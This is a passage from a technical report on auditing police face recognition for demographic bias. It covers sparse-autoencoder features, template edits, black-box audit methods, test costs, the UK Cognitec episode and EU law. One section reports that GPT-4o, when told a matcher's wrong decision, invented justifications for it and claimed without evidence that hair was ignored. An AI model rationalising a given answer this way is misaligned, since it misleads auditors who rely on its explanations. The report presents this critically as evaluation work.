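To explain a gap between groups, the auditor would remove the direction from every template, reset the threshold to give the same overall false match rate, and compare each group's errors before and after. Todorov and colleagues cite several privacy methods that suppress sex, age or ethnicity in templates while keeping them usable for matching, so the operation is practical. However, those methods aim to hide an attribute rather than measure its effect on errors.

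### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each template *x* as a sum of a few entries from a long list of vectors:

$$x\approx\sum_n z_n\,d_n$$

Each vector *d<sub>n</sub>* has 512 numbers, like the template, and *z<sub>n</sub>* is the strength of entry *n* in this photograph. Training adjusts the list so that the sum comes close to the template while nearly all the strengths are zero. SCOUT's list has 8,192 entries, of which about 32 are active for a typical photograph. Ideally, each entry, or sparse feature, corresponds to one recognisable property, such as baldness or thick glasses, but the training does not guarantee this.

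Using few features makes the description shorter but less complete. SCOUT's rebuilt templates have an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, depending on the matcher, so about 30 to 40% of a template's squared length is missing from the description. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) used lists of 65,536 entries. One of its autoencoders rebuilds AdaFace templates almost perfectly, but it uses 400 active features to describe each 512-number template.

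FaceMINT, a free software library, extends the approach of a workshop paper, *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Two examiners sampled 200 features from each autoencoder that were active in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs. To find out what each feature represents, they separately looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and they counted it as interpretable only if they agreed on its meaning.

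That choice makes it easier to spot a pattern, but is a poor one for this kind of audit. Dark skin and long hair occur in far more than one photograph in a thousand, so a feature that responded to all such faces would fall outside the sample. The choice favours rare properties, such as "infants" and "thick glasses", which Rot and colleagues use as examples.

Rot and colleagues validate a feature by editing the photograph rather than the template. For example, they remove a person's glasses and check that the "thick glasses" feature falls to zero while the others stay the same. They also measure the similarity between the templates of the original and edited photographs, which they want to remain high. The first check tests whether the feature responds to glasses, but the similarity is more interesting to an auditor, because a large drop would suggest that the matcher relies on glasses.

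### Moving a template towards a concept

SCOUT, which appeared in August 2026, replaces the examiners with CLIP. A user types phrases such as "bald person", and CLIP selects the 1,024 photographs that fit best and the 1,024 that fit worst. SCOUT then looks for features that are active much more often in the best-fitting set. It keeps a feature only if CLIP also assigns the concept to at least 80% of the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most strongly, counting each person only once.

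Todorov and colleagues then move the template along the feature:

$$x'=\frac{x+\alpha\,u}{\|x+\alpha\,u\|}$$

where *u* is the feature's vector scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the move. To see the result, they use another network to turn the altered template back into a face. For baldness, a move of 0.4 raised CLIP's confidence that the face was bald by 0.28 to 0.53 on average, across four matchers.

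CLIP both selects the feature and scores the result. Using different phrases for the two steps helps, but it can't make up for CLIP recognising a concept poorly. In tests by Manojlovska and colleagues, the standard version of CLIP had an AUC of only 0.57 for "Black", so an auditor who searched for "dark skin" would need to check the photographs CLIP selected before trusting the feature.

The SCOUT experiments also measured errors. Todorov and colleagues set each matcher's threshold to give an FMR of 1% on the LFW news photographs, then moved one template in each genuine pair by α = 1 for each feature in turn. Averaged over all features, FNMR rose from between 0.20 and 0.33% to between 0.41 and 0.43%. The largest increase for any single feature was from 0.23 to 0.73%.

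Misses more than tripled, from about 7 to 22 if the test used LFW's standard 3,000 genuine pairs. That is an increase of half a percentage point, and the paper describes matching as essentially unchanged. The threshold was also very lenient. Its FMR of 1% is more than 300 times the rate at which NIST compares demographic groups, so a genuine pair could lose a lot of similarity and still match. Moving a template by 1 along a feature at right angles to it reduces its similarity to the original to 0.71, so the same move could cause many more misses at a stricter threshold. The paper doesn't report what the most damaging feature represents, or whether the extra misses fell on particular groups.

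It doesn't report false matches after the move either, and these would need careful handling. Suppose an auditor moves both templates of an impostor pair by α along a feature that is at right angles to each of them. The new score is

$$s'=\frac{s+\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

Adding the same feature direction to two templates makes them more alike, whatever the feature represents. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.22 when α is 0.4 and 0.55 when α is 1. An auditor who moved pairs of templates towards "East Asian" and saw the scores rise would therefore have learned nothing about how the matcher treats East Asian faces. The size of the move has to match a difference that occurs between real templates. Removing a direction avoids this problem because it only takes away what the templates already contained.

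### Features with no effect

A sparse feature can closely match a property's direction in a network without affecting the network's output. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy network that compresses 32 known properties into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. He counted a property as recovered if one of the autoencoder's features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the property's true direction. He then presented each property alone and checked whether switching off the matching feature changed the output.

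A well-trained autoencoder recovered all 22 properties, but for two of them the matching entry was never active when the property was present, so switching it off had no effect. Both matches had a similarity above 0.999. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, the same failure occurred for 3 of the 18 recovered properties. Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2, an old language model, and found one such case among seven recovered concepts.

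The two failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the toy network had stored pairs of properties as opposite ends of one direction, and the autoencoder learned a single entry for each pair. An entry can only be active in the positive direction, so it responded to one property and not to the other.

Light and dark skin could plausibly form such a pair in a face template. An auditor who matched a "dark skin" probe to the nearest sparse feature, ignoring the sign, might get one that is active only for light skin. Switching it off would leave the scores of dark-skinned people unchanged, and the auditor might conclude that skin tone doesn't matter. SCOUT's selection step should prevent this mistake because it requires the feature to be active in photographs that show the concept. Bal's rates come from a toy network and a language model, so they don't indicate how common the problem is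 in face matchers.

### Explanations in words

A simpler approach would be to ask a language model why two faces matched. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* tried this by giving GPT-4o 200 pairs of LFW photographs, including 100 pairs that AdaFace had misclassified. The researchers varied what they told GPT-4o about AdaFace's result and counted how often it correctly identified whether the photographs showed the same person.

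| Information given with the photographs | AdaFace's false non-matches | AdaFace's false matches | AdaFace's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's score and decision | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| The score, from an unnamed system | 38 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Nothing | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-4o could tell all of these people apart using only the photographs. When it was also given AdaFace's incorrect decision, it usually justified that decision. For one false match, it cited similar eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions, but without the decision it listed eye spacing as a difference between the same two photographs. In justifying the match, it also claimed that AdaFace had not used the difference in hair. GPT-4o had no evidence for this, so an auditor checking for reliance on hair would have been reassured without evidence.

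GPT-4o received the photographs but not AdaFace's templates, so it could describe the faces but could not explain AdaFace's decisions. Newer models are much better at comparing faces, but they would also lack the templates. Their descriptions can still help a reviewer, because some of AdaFace's errors came from bad crops or from the detector choosing the wrong person, and GPT-4o identified these problems in several cases.

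In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the templates themselves, but the text they trained it on is a problem because another model, Llama, wrote it from the photographs and the correct answers. Llama first described each face from its photograph. Given both descriptions and the correct answer, it then wrote a paragraph explaining why the two photographs did or did not show the same person. VerLM learned to write similar paragraphs from the templates.

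Nothing in those paragraphs was based on a matcher's decision. If a matcher had confused Ana with Bea, the training text for that pair would still have explained why they are different people. Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM on how closely its wording resembled Llama's, which doesn't measure whether it identified what affected a matcher's score. In the last stage of training, they adjusted the face network along with the language model, so the finished system no longer reads the original matcher's templates.

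An auditor with access to the templates could run a better test by removing the hair direction from two templates and giving VerLM the altered versions. If the score changed a lot but the explanation stayed the same, the explanation would be missing something that mattered to the score.

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap between matcher and explainer by using vision-language models as the matchers. Each model compares two photographs and gives a similarity score with a written justification. A third model combines the answers of two others. On 200,000 pairs from LFW, the best combination had an equal error rate of 1.17% when the third model received only the scores, and 1.22% when it received the justifications too. When it also had the photographs, adding the justifications lowered the best rate from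 1.08% to 1.06%.

The written reasons therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They did have some influence, since the third model tended to favor the lower score when the other two disagreed strongly. In photographs with several people, the reasons sometimes revealed that a model had compared the wrong faces, which a score alone would not have shown.

Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the explanations by reading a few difficult cases. They checked whether the explanations named visible, specific features or invented ones, but did not test whether the named features had affected the score. The models were also instructed to consider features such as the eyes, nose and jawline and to ignore background and clothing. This creates a further problem for an audit, because a justification that never mentions the background may only show that the model wrote what it was instructed to write.

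## Auditing a deployed system

Anyone can download an open face matcher and inspect its network, but police software is usually closed. British police forces mainly use software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. Vendors have little reason to share a network's weights, so an auditor may have only similarity scores, or only the list of candidates that an investigator would see.

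### Three levels of access

| Access | Tests it allows | Tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly everything, including gradient maps, scrambling the weights and removing a direction from templates | Tests that need the original training photographs |
| Similarity scores | Error rates at any threshold, masking maps, deletion and insertion, frequency masking, edits of skin, hair and background | Gradient maps and scrambling the weights |
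| Candidate lists | Error rates of searches at the operator's settings, and edits large enough to change the list | Ordinary masking maps, and direct measurement of small effects |

An auditor who sees only candidate lists can still estimate a candidate's score if the operator allows changes to the threshold. The auditor repeats the search at different thresholds to find where the candidate drops out. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten searches that each halve the remaining range locate the score to within 0.001.

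If the threshold is fixed, the auditor can edit a stored photograph and see how its rank changes. The other candidates' scores normally stay the same, so the auditor can compare the edited photograph against them. Editing the searched photograph instead would change every candidate's score. Both methods need a test copy of the database, since nobody should put altered faces into a live one.

A closed product also does its own face detection and alignment. A black square over one eye may shift the crop or stop the software from finding a face, and the change in score would then be poor evidence of how much the system relies on that eye. If the product lets staff mark the eyes by hand, as in the British test, an auditor can keep the crop fixed by marking the same positions in the original and edited images.

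Vendors use their own scoring scales, so auditors need to convert scores before comparing them across products. An auditor can run a large set of impostor pairs through the system and count how many score at least as high as a given score. Suppose an edit lowers a score from 3,300 to 3,100. If 1 in 100,000 impostor pairs score at least 3,300 and 1 in 20,000 score at least 3,100, impostor pairs reach the lower score five times as often.

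Gradient maps made with an open matcher may not show how a commercial one behaves. On the MORPH mugshots, ArcFace falsely matched African-American women more often than Caucasian women, while a commercial matcher falsely matched Caucasian women more often.

No one appears to have published an attribution audit of a deployed commercial face matcher. The closest public studies compare error rates, or sort photographs by brightness or by how much of the face is visible before running a commercial matcher on them.

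### What the tests cost

Masking maps require many scores. xFace places squares of three sizes in 21 × 21, 20 × 20 and 17 × 17 positions, producing 1,130 covered versions of one photograph and 2,260 for a pair. Each version needs its own pass through the network, so mapping 10,000 pairs takes 22.6 million passes. At ten passes a second, this would take 26 days of continuous running. CorrRISE, with 500 masks for each photograph, would need 10 million passes.

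The skin-lightness edit takes much less computation than the maps. Applying seven shifts to one photograph and then to both, with a placebo each time, produces 28 scores per pair, or 280,000 for 10,000 pairs. An auditor with a limited budget could run the edits on every pair and make maps for only 200 of them, which adds 452,000 passes. If the auditor can see only candidate lists, finding each score by repeated halving takes ten times as much work, which makes large-scale mapping impractical.

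### Choosing pairs and hypotheses

Edits change decisions mainly for pairs near the threshold, and few impostor pairs are that close. Two thousand women form about 2 million pairs, of which only 60 are false matches at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003. The auditor therefore has to score all 2 million pairs once, then select the ones worth editing.

Testing only the false matches would bias the result. These pairs were selected for scoring above the threshold, some only just, so almost any disturbance will push a few below it. The auditor also needs pairs from just below the threshold, and has to weight them by how many pairs each one represents.

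Suppose 1,940 pairs score within 0.05 below the threshold and the auditor tests 194 of them, one in ten. An edit removes 12 of the 60 false matches and turns 3 of the 194 pairs into new ones. Because each tested pair represents ten, the 3 new false matches represent about 30, and the estimated total rises from 60 to 78. Without this weighting, the total would be 51 and the edit would seem to prevent false matches. Since 3 is a small count, a careful auditor would test more pairs in this band before relying on the estimate of 78. A small random sample of pairs scoring below the band would show whether they can cross the threshold too.

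The number of questions also matters. Testing three features in six demographic groups for two kinds of error makes 36 tests. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with a p-value below 0.05 would be

$$1-0.95^{36}\approx 0.84$$

Holm's method corrects for running 36 tests and misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni's. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the smallest p-value were 0.001, it would pass, since 0.05/36 is about 0.0014. If the next were 0.004, it would fail, and the auditor would report one finding.

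No correction can account for hypotheses that the auditor tried informally while browsing maps. A simple safeguard is to divide the people, not the pairs, into two halves. The auditor can explore the first half freely, write down each hypothesis (the feature, the groups, the direction of the effect, the threshold and the smallest change that would matter), and then test only those hypotheses on the second half. If maps from the first half suggest that the system relies on fringes, the auditor can edit fringes in the second half and check whether any decisions change.

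### What followed the British test

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the Cognitec test in winter 2023. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test describes a database of about 19 million custody images, which police search around 25,000 times a month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias.

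The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council official in charge of the database later defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The harm to investigations depends on how many of the 10,500 lost leads included the right person. In the test by the National Physical Laboratory, the software found 87 to 98% of people at a threshold of 0.90, depending on ethnic group. If real searches used equally good pictures and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, most of the lost leads were probably false. But police often search with stills from CCTV or doorbell cameras,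 and correct matches on those may score much lower, in which case the forces' complaint was at least partly justified. Checking a sample of the lost leads against the outcome of each investigation could have helped to settle this without attribution tools.

Wilding and Boffey report that neither the Home Office nor the council would disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false positives is large. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in its blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match, and attributes these figures to the police inspectorate.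 This match rate also suggests a low threshold, although the mix of pictures may have changed since 2024.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to an official answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Home Office published the report that December. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator was urging forces to follow its recommendations on data governance.

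The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that the vendor had since reached version 5.9. Cognitec says later upgrades greatly reduced bias. The upgrades also replaced the face detector, so an auditor who tested version 5.9 couldn't assume that version 5.5 cropped faces the same way.

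The Home Office chose a different product, Idemia's MBSS, as the replacement. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that MBSS has settings at which it is highly accurate with no significant demographic variation. By November 2026, the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new algorithm as "without bias" and promised it to forces from 2027.

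That goes further than the earlier finding, which applied only to some settings. The old software had a setting that greatly reduced bias, but police forces rejected it. The Home Office says police can change the new software's settings nationally as a matter of operational policy, so the same pressure for more leads could arise again.

In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published its inspection of police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which means searching with a picture taken earlier. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Inspectors also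 found that users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### What attribution could have added

An attribution audit was feasible in 2024 because the laboratory already had the software's scores. At a threshold of 0.80, about 58 searches for Black women returned a false positive. Mapping one wrong candidate for each of these searches would have taken about 131,000 passes, or less than four hours at ten passes a second. With only about 60 women in the sample, auditors could have used the maps to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They could then have tested the best hypotheses by editing a larger set of custody photographs.

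The results might have given officials more options than raising or lowering the threshold. Police have trained staff check every candidate by eye, and they responded to the test by reissuing the training and guidance for those staff. If edits had shown that similar hairstyles caused many of the false matches, police could have trained reviewers to ignore hair. Without that training, a reviewer may accept a false match for the same reason the software did. If no edit had made much difference, the case for replacing the matcher quickly would have been stronger.

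The test also could not have revealed whether the backdrop favours candidates from particular forces, because the laboratory's database held custody photographs from only one force. The national database combines photographs from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several others, and their custody suites may have different walls. A background-swap test would be an easy way to check the replacement for this problem before it goes into service.

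Attribution would have been little help in choosing a threshold, which was the main decision. That choice means deciding how many false leads are acceptable for each correct one, and the error rates already showed how unequally the false leads would fall. An attribution map also couldn't show whether police had wronged anyone. Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs' documents from November 2025 record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. Finding out would require complete records of searches and what officers did next, and CaraComp reports that police don't always log their searches.

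Giving attribution maps to investigators could do harm. An officer who already mistakes a match for evidence may find the match more convincing if a map highlights the eyes and nose, whether or not the map is faithful.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats systems that identify people remotely as high-risk. This category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify a person's claimed identity, such as phone-unlocking software. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, subject to exceptions in other laws.

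That wording does not require an attribution map. A police force could plausibly comply by disclosing that a search had returned the person as a candidate, how officers checked the match and what other evidence they used. Article 13 is more relevant to an auditor because it requires the vendor's instructions to describe, where applicable, any features of the system that help to explain its output and, where appropriate, how well it performs on particular groups. Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

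The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for this kind of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An auditor should check the amended text for the date that now applies.

The Act doesn't bind British police. Public bodies in Britain have to consider equality when they exercise their functions, but the inspectorate found no comprehensive statute on facial recognition. The Home Office promises one in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also says police technology must undergo independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. An outcome audit could meet that requirement without explaining why any error occurred.

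### What to report

Readers of an audit need enough detail to judge its claim and repeat the test. They need the same details when an edit has no effect, because a well-run null result can rule out a suspected cause. The example in the table is invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The feature, the group and the kind of error, and whether the claim is about reliance or the cause of a gap | Similar fringes cause some false matches between Black women; the audit did not test whether they explain the gap with White women |
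| Access | Weights, scores or candidate lists, and who ran the software | Scores only, on the operator's test server |
| Matcher version | Product, version, face detector, crop and threshold | Version 5.5 with its own detector, eyes marked by hand, threshold 0.80 |
| Test of the map | A test on the audited pairs, with a random baseline | Covering the top 10% of pixels lowered scores by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for random pixels |
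| Controlled edit | What changed, what stayed fixed and the control | Fringe replaced with swept-back hair in the stored photograph; control used another picture of the same fringe |
| Effect size | Matches lost and gained, weighted to the full set of pairs, with an interval that allows for repeated people | Net fall of 17 false matches out of 60, after subtracting the control's effect (95% interval 8 to 26) |
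| Remedy | The proposed change, its likely cost and how to check it | Tell reviewers to give hair no weight, then measure how many true and false matches they accept |
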